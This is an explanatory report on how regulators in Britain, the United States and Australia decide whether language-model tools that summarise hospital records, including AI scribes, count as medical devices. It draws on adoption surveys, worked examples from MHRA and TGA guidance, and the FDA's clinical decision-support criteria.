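# Regulation of language-model tools that summarise or interpret health records in hospitals

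## What the tools do and which rules can reach them

A summarisation tool condenses a patient's record or a consultation using a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Hospitals use such tools to draft discharge letters and to brief the next shift of nurses. Some of these tools, called AI scribes, write a note from the recorded speech of a consultation. British officials call them ambient voice technology.

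Regulators in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have to decide whether software that summarises or interprets health records is a medical device, an aid to clinical decisions or an office tool. Their decision determines how much evidence is required before a hospital can use it. The classification is difficult because a summary is paperwork that doctors also rely on when treating patients.

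### How many hospitals use them

The best national figures are American. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 77% used generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) in 2025. AI scribes were by far the most common use, at 73%. Fewer hospitals used a model on the written record: 34% to generate "discharge summaries for patients", 33% to summarise the chart for a nursing handover and 26% to summarise it when a patient moved between care settings. The 34% item could cover a plain-language sheet for the patient as well as the clinical letter, so it is an unreliable guide to how many hospitals draft the letter this way.

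The 77% is also not directly comparable with the 31.5% that *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported for 2024, because that paper counted only generative AI built into the record system. On that narrower measure the 2025 figure is 61%, so use roughly doubled in a year. The 2025 survey closed in October, and current use is probably higher.

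Use can also grow quickly within one hospital group. Duke University's health system in North Carolina built its own tool, Scout, which searches and summarises a single patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over eleven months, and 40% of the tasks were requests to summarise or synthesise. Two-thirds of the users started in the last 29 days, after Duke opened Scout to doctors and advanced practice providers across the system.

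### From record to summary

A hospital record is a collection of documents that many people write at different times for different purposes. It holds the clerking note (the history and examination a doctor takes on admission), ward-round entries, specialist reviews, operation notes, nursing notes, drug charts and test results. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes a drafting system built on records from a group of five London hospitals, reports that about 80% of the record is free text. A discharge summary is the account of the stay that goes to whoever looks after the patient next. One doctor usually writes it, and has to find the diagnoses, treatment, medicines, allergies and follow-up plan in those documents, including for parts of the stay that the doctor never saw.

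A summarisation tool works in five steps. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes them for a commercial tool at a Dutch university hospital. Epic, which sells the hospital its record system, built the tool on GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model. Newer tools differ mostly in the first step.

In that step, retrieval, the Epic tool collects the patient's problem list, coded events and certain types of clinical note. Laboratory results, vital signs and scan findings reach the model only if somebody wrote them into a note. Carenzo and colleagues left out some nursing notes and meeting records because the doctors on the team judged them less useful. Scout searches in several rounds and covers laboratory results and medicines as well as notes. A fact that retrieval misses will also be missing from the summary unless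 the model guesses it. During testing in May 2026, the Duke team found that Scout's retrieval component could, rarely, fail partway through a task and leave the model to write its answer with no evidence. The team moved its evidence check to just before the final answer.

Next the documents have to fit into the model's input. Models measure text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and both the Dutch and the London tool had a limit of 128,000 tokens, somewhat under 100,000 English words. The record of a long stay can exceed that. Carenzo and colleagues cut oversized records into five overlapping pieces and told the model to remove repeated passages from each without changing the remaining words. So for the longest stays, which are often the most complicated, a model edited the record before summarising it. At Duke, users choose a time window, and the team replaced the option to search a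 patient's whole history with a two-year limit.

The model then generates the summary one token at a time, predicting each from the input and from patterns in its training text. Written instructions, called a prompt, guide it. In its prompt, Epic specifies the audience and structure, tells the model to leave out routine detail and discourages inferences that the notes do not support. Epic keeps the exact wording confidential, and the hospital used the same prompt for every specialty. Generation does not include checking the finished sentences against the record, so a maker has to add that check.

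In the fourth step, the tool shows the text to a clinician. Scout attaches a citation to each claim, and clicking the citation opens the note or data point behind it. In routine use at the Dutch hospital, the summary appears as an editable draft that doctors must review and edit. Last, someone saves the text to the record, where it becomes source material for the next reader and possibly for the next summary, so one mistake could be copied forward for years.

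An AI scribe starts with audio, which it turns into a transcript, but the later steps are much the same. The two kinds of product also increasingly overlap. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists functions that include taking in outside information from health records, writing referral letters and suggesting actions such as referrals.

### Condensing, interpreting and getting it wrong

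A tool condenses a record when it restates the contents in fewer words, and interprets it when it adds something the record does not state, such as a suggested diagnosis, a risk or a next step. For example, a record might give a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, as 90, 130 and then 180. A summary that lists the three values condenses. "Kidney function is worsening" goes slightly further, and "probable kidney injury from the antibiotic" is clearly interpretation.

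NHS England suggests that buyers find out whether a product's summaries are extractive (taken directly from the transcript) or abstractive (combining information into new text). Language models mostly write abstractive summaries, but rewording alone does not settle whether a tool is a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, looks at what the maker intends the output to do. In MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a recurring feature of administrative software is that the maker does not intend it "to derive or recommend any new information" that would affect a clinical decision.

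Staff can use the same text box to summarise a record or to interpret it. Duke designed Scout not to diagnose or recommend treatment, yet Yeh and colleagues classed 15% of its tasks as requests to evaluate or derive something. Many of those requests may be harmless, such as checking whether a patient meets the entry criteria for a trial. Still, a hospital that buys a tool to summarise records cannot assume that its staff will use it only for that.

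Summaries go wrong in two basic ways, hallucination and omission, which Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source record does not support. Duke's clinicians found this kind of error in April 2026 while testing a discharge-summary task on Scout. The model sometimes misread doses that a note described in prose and added them up to a wrong total. The total looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke then instructed the tool to copy medication text word for word and do no dose arithmetic, and no faulty output reached a patient's chart. An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the record that the output leaves out, such as a serious bleed described in the ward notes.

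Both definitions measure the summary against the record. If the record is wrong, a perfectly faithful summary will be wrong as well.

### One patient and four versions of a tool

This section uses the example of a tool that works from the record of a patient who is about to go home. The legal arguments depend on the details of what the tool does next, so the example has four versions.

| Version | What the tool does | What the doctor does |
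|---|---|---|
| A | Drafts a discharge summary | Edits and signs the draft |
| B | Also ranks the patient's problems and describes trends | Edits and signs the draft |
| C | Also suggests a diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects the suggestion, edits and signs |
| D | Files the summary and places orders | Nothing before the tool acts |

Version D is further off than the others but plausible. In its 2026 letter to hospitals, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England wrote that these products are likely to progress to creating discharge summaries and ordering medicines or tests. Under the letter, users remain responsible for approving a tool's output before anyone relies on it.

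In the test case, the patient came into hospital taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, and a doctor stopped it after a bleed. The summary lists the drug as current. This could happen if the model picks up the clerking note, which lists the drug among the patient's medicines, but misses a later ward-round entry that records the bleed and the decision to stop. Listing the drug as current is a hallucination, because the record as a whole does not support it. If the summary also leaves out the bleed, that omission is more serious than it looks, because the next doctor then has no reason to doubt the drug list.

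With Version A, a doctor who remembers the bleed can delete the line. Version B might rank the risk of clots above the risk of bleeding, which makes the wrong entry look like a considered judgment. Version C might suggest a dose. Version D could order the drug, and the patient could be taking it again before any doctor has read the summary.

### Who is involved, and four kinds of rule

Five parties are connected to that error. The model developer trained the underlying language model, usually a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that other companies build specific products on. The product maker turned it into a hospital tool. The hospital put the tool into use, which makes it the deployer. A clinician signed the summary, and the patient bears the consequences. In the Dutch hospital, the first three were OpenAI, Epic and the University Medical Centre Groningen, and the research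 team there could not choose or replace the model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, drew the same distinction between developer and maker in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). It noted that companies do not generally intend foundation models as medical devices, and that the firms that adapt them are usually different ones. Device law puts its main duties on the manufacturer, the body legally responsible for the device, which need not have trained the model inside it. One organisation can also hold more than one role. Duke both makes and deploys Scout, and a hospital that downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can run, may end up in the same position.

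Device law is the only one of the four kinds of rule that can keep a product off the market until somebody has checked it. It applies only to medical devices, which are products, including software, that the maker intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Whether a product is a device therefore depends on its intended purpose ("intended use" in US law), which is what the maker says the product is for in its labels, instructions and advertising. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes with identical functions, where only one is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", while the other is sold as a way to summarise conversations. A disclaimer in small print does not undo such a claim.

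Once a product counts as a medical device, its risk class determines how much checking it gets. British law has classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and an independent approved body must certify products in class IIa or above before sale. These checks are called premarket review. Part of the evidence comes from validation, which is testing that shows the tool does its stated job well enough in the setting where people will use it. Postmarket monitoring checks its performance after sale.

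The adoption figures show that American hospitals have taken up generative AI on a large scale, but premarket review has barely reached it so far. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, none of them generative, MedTech Dive reported. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the outlet that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to administrative work.

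Rules on records and hospitals apply whether or not the tool is a medical device. In England, a hospital that adopts a scribe must assess the risks to patients' data and, under a national clinical safety standard, keep a safety case and a hazard log. If a patient is harmed, liability law decides who pays. NHS England warns hospitals that they may still be liable for claims arising from AI products, particularly where they owe the patient a duty they cannot delegate, and advises them to settle each side's responsibilities in the contract with the supplier. Individual clinicians are professionally responsible for what they sign. The anticoagulant example could therefore involve the hospital's safety log, a compensation claim and the doctor's professional record, even if device law did not apply to the tool.

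There are five competing views on how much device law should regulate these tools. The first is that a summary a doctor reviews before signing is only documentation, and needs no more device regulation than a typed dictation. The second is that software should be exempt from device review, even when it makes recommendations, as long as the clinician can see and check the basis for them. The third, opposing view is that condensing a record is already clinical interpretation, because choosing what to leave out is a judgement. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) in London has made the related objection that similar tools could face different rules depending on how their makers market them. The fourth is that hospitals should have the main responsibility, testing each tool on their own patients, monitoring it in use and withdrawing it if it fails. The newest is that generative tools should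 be examined roughly as clinicians are, by testing their competence and then supervising them. The FDA floated this idea in August 2026 in its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not yet even draft guidance.

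## The view that a reviewed summary is only documentation

Supporters of this view think a summarisation tool has no medical purpose as long as it adds nothing to the record and a clinician reviews what it writes. They accept that a good summary helps doctors treat patients, but argue that many things, such as filing systems, help doctors without having a medical purpose.

The MHRA took this position in its guidance of July 2026 and supported it with two comparisons. Software that reproduces a medical text on a screen may help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but its purpose is only to reproduce the text. Software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts may produce something valuable for clinical decisions, but writing up the meeting is not a medical purpose, "regardless of the documentation's clinical utility". The first comparison is weak because a copy, unlike a summary, leaves nothing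 out. The second is much closer to a discharge summary, so someone who regards the minutes of a case conference as paperwork needs a reason to treat a drafted discharge letter differently.

Suppliers also argue for proportionate regulation. The British technology trade body techUK, in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), objected to "identical requirements on an AI scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm". It described most scribes on the market as administrative tools that "do not diagnose, treat, or make clinical decisions". Australian evidence (below) gives some reason to doubt that description of the market.

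Clinicians who want the tools mostly argue that they save time. NHS England cites a study it sponsored in which scribes increased direct interaction with patients by 23.5% and shortened appointments by 8.2%. These figures measure time, not the accuracy of the notes. Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argued in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, rather than regulation. His employer would benefit if regulators agreed, but careless reading of drafts is a problem whatever the product's legal status.

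Doctors disagree on this. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, the MHRA's decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who said it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess. Some experts also objected that scribes compress the audio before transcribing it and discard sound that the software treats as unimportant. If so, even a plain transcript may lack something the patient said, and checking the summary against the transcript will not reveal the omission.

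### How the UK reversed its position

NHS England started from nearly the opposite view in its first guidance on scribes, published on 27 April 2025. As HTN reported in *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), products that only transcribe were "likely not medical devices", but products that use generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify". The guidance based the distinction partly on how easily a user can check the output. A qualified person can verify a transcript without much trouble, whereas NHS England treated generative summarisation as "high functionality". It said it developed this part of the guidance with the MHRA and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals.

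In June 2025 medical device status changed from "likely" to required for scribes that generated summaries. They now needed at least Class I status, as The Medical Republic reported in *NHS drops 'medical device' bomb on AI scribes in UK*. Scribes that went further, for example by generating diagnoses or management plans, needed Class IIa. Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS bodies telling them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers whose products did not meet NHS standards, according to *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* in HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers. In October NHS England made Class I status a condition of entry to its planned national registry of suppliers, in *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025).

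On 29 June, about five months after the registry opened, HSJ (2026) reported that the MHRA was about to drop the device requirement for most suppliers. The guidance followed on 29 July. In a joint letter that day, NHS England and the MHRA told hospitals that some products "solely intended to transcribe and summarise clinical conversations", draft correspondence or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices under the current rules, which date from 2002. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said the aim was "to remove ambiguity", HTN reported in *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies*.

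NHS England clearly reversed its policy, but the MHRA's earlier view is harder to pin down because the agency helped with the 2025 text. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), called the change a clarification of how the MHRA applies existing rules, and the 2002 regulations are the same. techUK described device status for these tools as "always a cautionary, interim position". But a letter ordering hospitals to stop using non-compliant products does not suggest an interim position, and the suppliers who registered to get onto the list will not have experienced it as one.

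Patients may have lost less protection than the change of policy suggests, because makers of Class I devices certify themselves. The consultancy 8fold Governance wrote that the hurried registrations led NHS leaders and commentators to question the quality of the controls behind them, which damaged trust in device status generally. The best practical argument for the new position is probably that buyers may put too much trust in a label that suppliers can hurriedly award themselves.

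However, Class I status makes the manufacturer legally responsible for postmarket monitoring, a duty that device law does not place on the maker of an administrative tool. Hospitals still have the NHS safety standards and the registry, but those put more of the work on the hospital.

techUK points out that hospitals remain free to insist on device status when they buy. This is an awkward remedy. Status follows from the maker's intended purpose, so a supplier whose product only summarises would presumably have to start claiming a medical purpose in order to qualify.

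The line between documentation tools and medical devices could also change again, because the July guidance interprets the current regulations and in September the MHRA published recommendations for a new framework in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

### The nine examples

The MHRA illustrates its position with nine imaginary products.

| Example | What the product does | Medical device? |
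|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation | No |
| 2 | Summarises a consultation | No |
| 3 | Sorts information from a consultation into fields such as a problem list or medication list | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named in the consultation | No |
| 5 | Drafts a discharge summary or letter, using the patient's record | No |
| 6 | Summarises, and offers "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatment | Yes |
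| 7 | Summarises, but the maker claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| 8 | Saves its notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

For all five products that fall outside device law, a clinician reviews the output and the maker does not intend the software to add anything clinically new. The MHRA interprets this narrowly. The coding tool in Example 4 is allowed to match a code to a condition that the doctor named aloud, but not to deduce a condition from the symptoms the patient described.

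Example 5 matters most for hospitals because it covers more than the consultation. The product it describes may retrieve information from the patient's record and draft a discharge summary for a clinician to edit. The MHRA reasons that the product presents "existing medical information about that patient in a draft format". The MHRA does not discuss how the software chooses what to include, although that choice is most of the work of summarising a long hospital stay.

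The guidance also has a small gap in scope, because it concerns products that use ambient voice technology, while tools such as Epic's work from the written record. The MHRA's reasoning depends on a product's purpose, not its technology, so it should apply to record-only tools too, but none of the nine examples is clearly such a tool.

In Example 6, the maker's labels or advertising describe an administrative product and deny that the software gives clinical recommendations. But a user can ask for the summary again with "insights", which include suggested diagnoses and treatments, and the sales material discusses this feature. The MHRA treats the product as a device because the maker built and promoted a diagnostic function.

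Example 7 is the scribe already described, which is a device only because of its maker's claims. Example 8 is the agent, which saves its own notes, works out which tests the patient needs and orders them, all without asking first. In Example 9 the clinician reviews the suggested diagnoses, but the software shows little or none of its reasoning, so the clinician has to rely on the output instead of their own knowledge. The MHRA stresses this point but gives no companion example in which the software shows its reasoning. For people who want to exempt software whose basis a clinician can check, the main question is whether showing the reasoning would take a product out of device law.

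### Disclaimers, updates and classes

A label such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not undo a medical claim made elsewhere, even on a website or in a sales presentation. The MHRA also distrusts such labels because, in safety engineering, warnings are the weakest way to reduce a risk. A maker should first design the risk out or add some other protection. In Example 6, the screen carries a warning that insights do not replace traditional methods of diagnosis, but the product still has a button that produces a diagnosis.

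An update can also turn a product into a medical device. A language model that can summarise a record can usually suggest a diagnosis as well, so a supplier may need little more than a new prompt and button to add that feature. A hospital could therefore buy an administrative tool and find after an update that it is running an uncertified medical device. The MHRA expects makers to reconsider whether device law applies each time they change a product. NHS England and the MHRA advise hospitals to write contracts that let them manage such changes, including updates to the underlying model.

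Once a product is a device, the maker has to work out its class. Great Britain still uses rules from a 1993 EU directive (Northern Ireland follows the newer EU regulation). Rule 12 puts software in Class I unless another rule puts it higher. Under Rule 10, a product is in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". The MHRA interprets this broadly: software allows direct diagnosis if it gives the diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for making one, or if its maker claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic work. One of the MHRA's examples is a scribe that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, where the doctor is meant to rely on the figure when choosing treatment.

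The step from Class I to Class IIa is arguably bigger than the step into Class I, because an outside body has to certify a Class IIa product. At least one scribe has been certified. iatroX's *AI Scribe Regulatory Status Tracker 2026* (2026) records that TORTUS received Class IIa certification on 24 June 2026, five weeks before the new guidance.

Marketing can affect the software's class as well as whether it counts as a medical device. The MHRA does not assign a class to the summariser in Example 7, but claiming that software "guides diagnosis" sounds very much like claiming that it supports diagnostic work. If that reading is right, the same software needs either no registration or outside certification, depending on how it is marketed.

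### The four versions of the discharge tool

Version A, the plain draft, matches Example 5, so it is not a device, and the anticoagulant error does not change that. The MHRA accepts that a generative product will sometimes produce outputs its maker did not intend, and says these do not in themselves create a new intended purpose. In Example 3, an administrative tool may fill in the list of current medicines, which is the entry that was wrong in the test case, provided a clinician confirms it.

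It is unclear whether Version B, which also ranks the patient's problems and describes trends, counts as administrative. None of the nine examples involves ranking or trends. Version B could be administrative because every problem and test result was already in the record, and an ordered list is not a recommendation. But the tools the MHRA treats as administrative are not meant to add new information, and an order of importance or a statement that kidney function is worsening is new information if nobody wrote it down. Monitoring disease is also one of the purposes that make a product a device.

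Whether Version B is a medical device probably depends on the details. If it lists information in date order, it seems not to be one. That is much harder to argue if the list is in order of urgency, and advertising the tool as spotting patients who are getting worse would be enough to make it a device. It might then be Class I, or Class IIa if the trend counts as decisive information for a diagnosis. Two suppliers could reasonably disagree about which of these three positions applies.

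Version C suggests a diagnosis or a treatment, so it is a device under Examples 6 and 9. If it suggests diagnoses, it is very likely Class IIa. The class of a version that suggested only doses is less certain, because Rule 10 is about diagnosis, not dosing. On a literal reading, that version could fall back into Class I, and its maker could certify it without outside review. This seems a strange result for a tool that might recommend restarting an anticoagulant after a bleed.

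Version D files the summary and places orders on its own, so it is a device under Example 8. However, the tool in that example both saves notes without review and orders tests. The MHRA gives no example of a tool that files unreviewed summaries but orders nothing. Such a tool would lack the review that all five administrative examples include, but it would not make any treatment decisions either.

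### Australia's version of the line

Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), gives eight examples that closely match the MHRA's first eight. Like the MHRA, it rejects general disclaimers and treats a plain summariser as a device if the maker markets it for diagnosis. The TGA has no equivalent of the MHRA's Example 9.

The important difference is that the TGA's discharge summary example adds the condition that the product "does not determine what is relevant from the patient's electronic health record". The TGA explains that the software must not assign clinical significance to any of the information. Read literally, this would disqualify most of the tools that hospitals use. Epic, for example, prompts the model to leave out routine detail, which requires it to judge what is routine. On that reading, Version A would be an administrative tool in Britain and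 quite possibly a device in Australia.

Elsewhere the TGA is more lenient. It lists drafting discharge summaries as an administrative function, and its table of functions says that software which selects or prioritises information becomes a device when it does so "to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions". By that test Version A is not a device, and Version B probably isn't either, since it ranks problems without suggesting anything. But the same table describes administrative summarising as done without assessing clinical significance, and it is hard to rank problems without assessing their significance. The TGA therefore recognises the problem of selection, which the MHRA does not address, but has not resolved it.

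Version C may also qualify for an exemption from the national device register in Australia. Software that only makes recommendations to a health professional can be exempt if it shows how it generated them and does not analyse information from another medical device. The second condition may exclude many hospital tools, because test results and vital signs generally come from devices. Exempt software is still a regulated device, and its maker has to notify the TGA.

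*AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the TGA evaluated 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a device. None of the suppliers had registered their product, and they relied on disclaimers instead. According to RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, developers had told the TGA that their scribes were not devices because the intended purpose was to summarise notes. The developers were applying the documentation view to products that in many cases did more than document. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that Tracey Duffy, head of the TGA's product quality division, said in August 2026 that the review had "moved into compliance action" after 12 months of talks with companies.

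Twelve products are a small sample from another country, and the TGA may have chosen ones it was already concerned about. Even so, eight out of twelve does not fit techUK's description of a market made up mostly of administrative tools. The documentation view could be correct about summaries but exempt few products if suppliers keep adding features.

### Does marketing decide the status?

Example 7 bears out the objection about marketing that the Royal College of Physicians raised in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*.

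The MHRA has a reasonable answer to part of this. Device law has always depended on intended purpose, so marketing alone can turn a product into a device. A company that tells hospitals its product improves diagnosis should have to prove it, even if the software is ordinary. A company also cannot avoid device regulation by describing a diagnostic feature as administrative, because the MHRA looks at "intended and actual functionality" and expects makers to consider what a reasonable user would think the product is for, given its design. The denials in Example 6 fail for this reason.

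The answer works less well for abilities that a maker neither advertises nor builds a button for. If a doctor types "what is the likely diagnosis?" into a summariser's free-text box, the model will probably answer unless the supplier has blocked such questions. Duke's experience with Scout suggests that a hospital cannot count on its staff to use such a tool only for summaries. The MHRA says that misuse does not in itself create a new intended purpose, but that makers should design products to behave consistently with the stated one.

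It is not obvious who enforces that expectation. The MHRA's guidance does not cover products that are not devices, so its design advice has legal force mainly for products that already count as devices. If an administrative summariser answers diagnostic questions too readily, its supplier would risk enforcement only if the MHRA decided that the design revealed a medical purpose, which the guidance allows it to do. It is unclear how often the MHRA would find out, since nobody has to register the product.

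Buyers would also have trouble finding out. For *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, researchers searched between 1 and 15 November 2025 for every AI scribe on sale to UK clinicians, using search engines, NHS procurement portals, the MHRA's public register and suppliers' own materials. They found 118 products. At the time, NHS England demanded at least Class I status for any scribe that summarised, but only nine suppliers explicitly claimed it. The researchers could confirm that six of the nine were on the register, under the same company or a clearly linked one.

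This shows that NHS England's 2025 requirement had made little visible difference to the market after five months. It does not show that the other 109 were breaking the law, since some may have been registered without advertising it, and under the MHRA's later guidance many would not have needed registration. The three claims that the researchers could not verify are a problem under either policy, because a hospital that relied on them may have been misled.

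Under the 2025 policy, a hospital could search the register for a summariser and treat its absence as a warning. Since the July guidance, absence may only mean that the supplier considers its product administrative, and the hospital has to compare the features with the sales claims to check whether that is right. For many products, it could not do this from public information. The researchers found 51 that required direct contact with the supplier or a demonstration, so the hospital would learn what these tools do, and what their makers claim for them, mainly from the companies' sales staff. (The researchers' access categories add up to 121 products, not 118, so the counts may be slightly off.)

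## The view that software needs no device review if a clinician can check its basis

British regulators treat a product that suggests a diagnosis as a medical device, even if a doctor reviews every suggestion. Under American law, software can recommend a diagnosis or treatment without being a device, as long as its maker intends clinicians to check the basis for the recommendation and not to rely mainly on the software. The idea is that a qualified reader who can see the reasons will catch a bad recommendation, so a regulator does not need to test the software first.

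Under the American rule, a tool can add a good deal to the record as long as its maker shows where the additions came from, whereas a maker who relies on the documentation view has to stop the tool from adding anything.

### What Congress excluded in 2016

The rule dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the main US statute on drugs and devices. The section lists software functions that do not count as devices, and three of these exclusions could cover a summarisation tool.

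One exclusion from device regulation covers software for administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, appointment schedules, admissions and laboratory workflow. The list does not mention clinical notes, but the law firm Covington points out that the FDA has previously signalled that it counts software that facilitates clinical documentation as administrative. If that includes tools that write summaries, their makers do not have to show that a clinician can check the basis of a summary.

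Another exclusion covers software that transfers, stores, converts or displays electronic patient records equivalent to a paper chart, on three conditions. Health care professionals, or people they supervise, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must be part of a certified health IT system, although the FDA does not currently enforce this condition. Finally, the function must not be "intended to interpret or analyze patient records" for the purpose of diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. Analysing records for another purpose does not break this last condition. A separate exclusion for software that displays laboratory results and other device data is stricter, because software intended to interpret or analyse the data for any purpose does not qualify.

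A summary written by a language model fits the records exclusion badly, because condensing a chart is more than converting its format. The FDA has also kept this exclusion narrow. In *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019), it changed "assessing" the need for an immunisation to "documenting" it, and replaced "log, track, or trend" with "record" in one of its examples. A tool that reports worsening kidney function describes a trend, so it does more than record.

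Software that loses the records exclusion is not automatically a device. In its online guide *Is the Software Function Intended to Serve as Electronic Patient Records?*, the FDA tells makers whose software interprets records that it "may be a device" and directs them to a later step. The remaining exclusion covers clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations for a decision about a patient.

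The FDA can withdraw some exclusions, so it matters which one applies. Under the U.S. Code, it can regulate record or decision-support software as a device if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the output. This power does not cover administrative software, so a summariser classed as administrative is harder for the FDA to regulate than one classed as decision support, even if they produce the same text.

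### The four criteria for decision support

The FDA explains how it applies the decision-support exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It published this guidance on 6 January, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance does not bind anyone, but it shows which products the FDA intends to pursue. Software has to meet all four criteria to escape device law:

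1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
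4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and not to rely primarily on them.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's inputs. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but the scan does not. The FDA also accepts a single blood pressure reading or potassium result, and a patient's earlier discharge summaries. A language model that reads only what clinicians have written should therefore easily meet both criteria.

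Criterion 3 limits what the software can produce and for whom. The FDA accepts a list of options, which may be ranked by priority, but not a specific directive. The audience must be health care professionals, including nurses and pharmacists. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device. This could affect the many American hospitals that use models to write discharge summaries for patients, if the summaries include advice. A maker could argue that the real user is the clinician who edits the summary before the patient sees it, but the FDA does not discuss that situation.

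A list of options makes no sense when only one treatment is appropriate. In such cases the FDA now uses enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce requirements that legally apply. The software remains a device and must still meet the other criteria, but its maker does not have to seek review.

Under Criterion 4, the FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. This includes alerts for stroke or sepsis. The FDA does not define urgency. It would use enforcement discretion for software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events, but not if the prediction is for the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that this does not make clear which longer periods would be acceptable. A discharge summary is rarely urgent in this sense, but a handover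 summary for a nurse about to take over an unstable patient might be.

The correction of 29 January deleted a stray reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of Criterion 3. Three weeks earlier, National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) had suggested that the reference was an oversight. The deletion makes no practical difference, because software for time-critical decisions still fails Criterion 4.

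### How repeated measurements can end the exemption

A tool that works only from the patient's record can still fail Criterion 1 if it analyses a "pattern", which the FDA defines as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. In one of the FDA's examples, software reads hourly blood oxygen (pulse oximetry) and heart rate measurements, which may come from the patient's record, and alerts a clinician to signs of deterioration. In another, software estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of blood tests over 24 hours for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Both products are devices, although each individual reading would count as ordinary medical information.

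But repeated results do not always count as a pattern. The FDA's list of exempt functions includes software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, a routine set of blood tests, and offers several options for intravenous fluids. In another FDA example, software predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate and oxygen level. That software is a device, but only because its output is too specific and too urgent. The FDA does not object to its use of daily readings.

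The FDA describes a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. Daily measurements seem to be usually acceptable and hourly ones not, but the troponin example does not fit this pattern, because doctors often take only a few troponin samples in a day. According to the National Law Review article, the FDA removed wording from the 2022 guidance that made sampling frequency an important consideration. However, one of its current examples, about intervals between heartbeats, still fails "due to the sampling frequency".

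The same sentence in a summary may or may not make the tool a device, depending on its source. If a nurse wrote "Oxygen levels fell overnight" in a note and the model repeated it, the tool is restating a professional's finding, but if the model worked it out from hourly readings, the tool has arguably analysed a pattern and become a device. Epic's tool, which gets such readings only through notes, would be less likely to count as a device than one that reads them directly. A maker could therefore protect the exemption by keeping raw data away from the model, even where the data would make the summary more accurate.

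### What the FDA has written about summaries

The FDA's list of functions that meet Criterion 3 includes "Patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)", which seems to cover a tool that drafts discharge summaries. The FDA's two illustrations are less helpful, because neither product summarises a hospital stay. One recommends assessments before discharge, such as a pain assessment. The other gathers possible care instructions after an operation, along with medication needs and follow-up instructions, to help a clinician put the discharge papers together.

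Software on the list still has to meet Criterion 4. If the FDA treats a drafted discharge summary as decision support, the American maker has to enable the doctor to check the summary's basis, whereas a British maker has no such duty under device law as long as a clinician reviews the draft.

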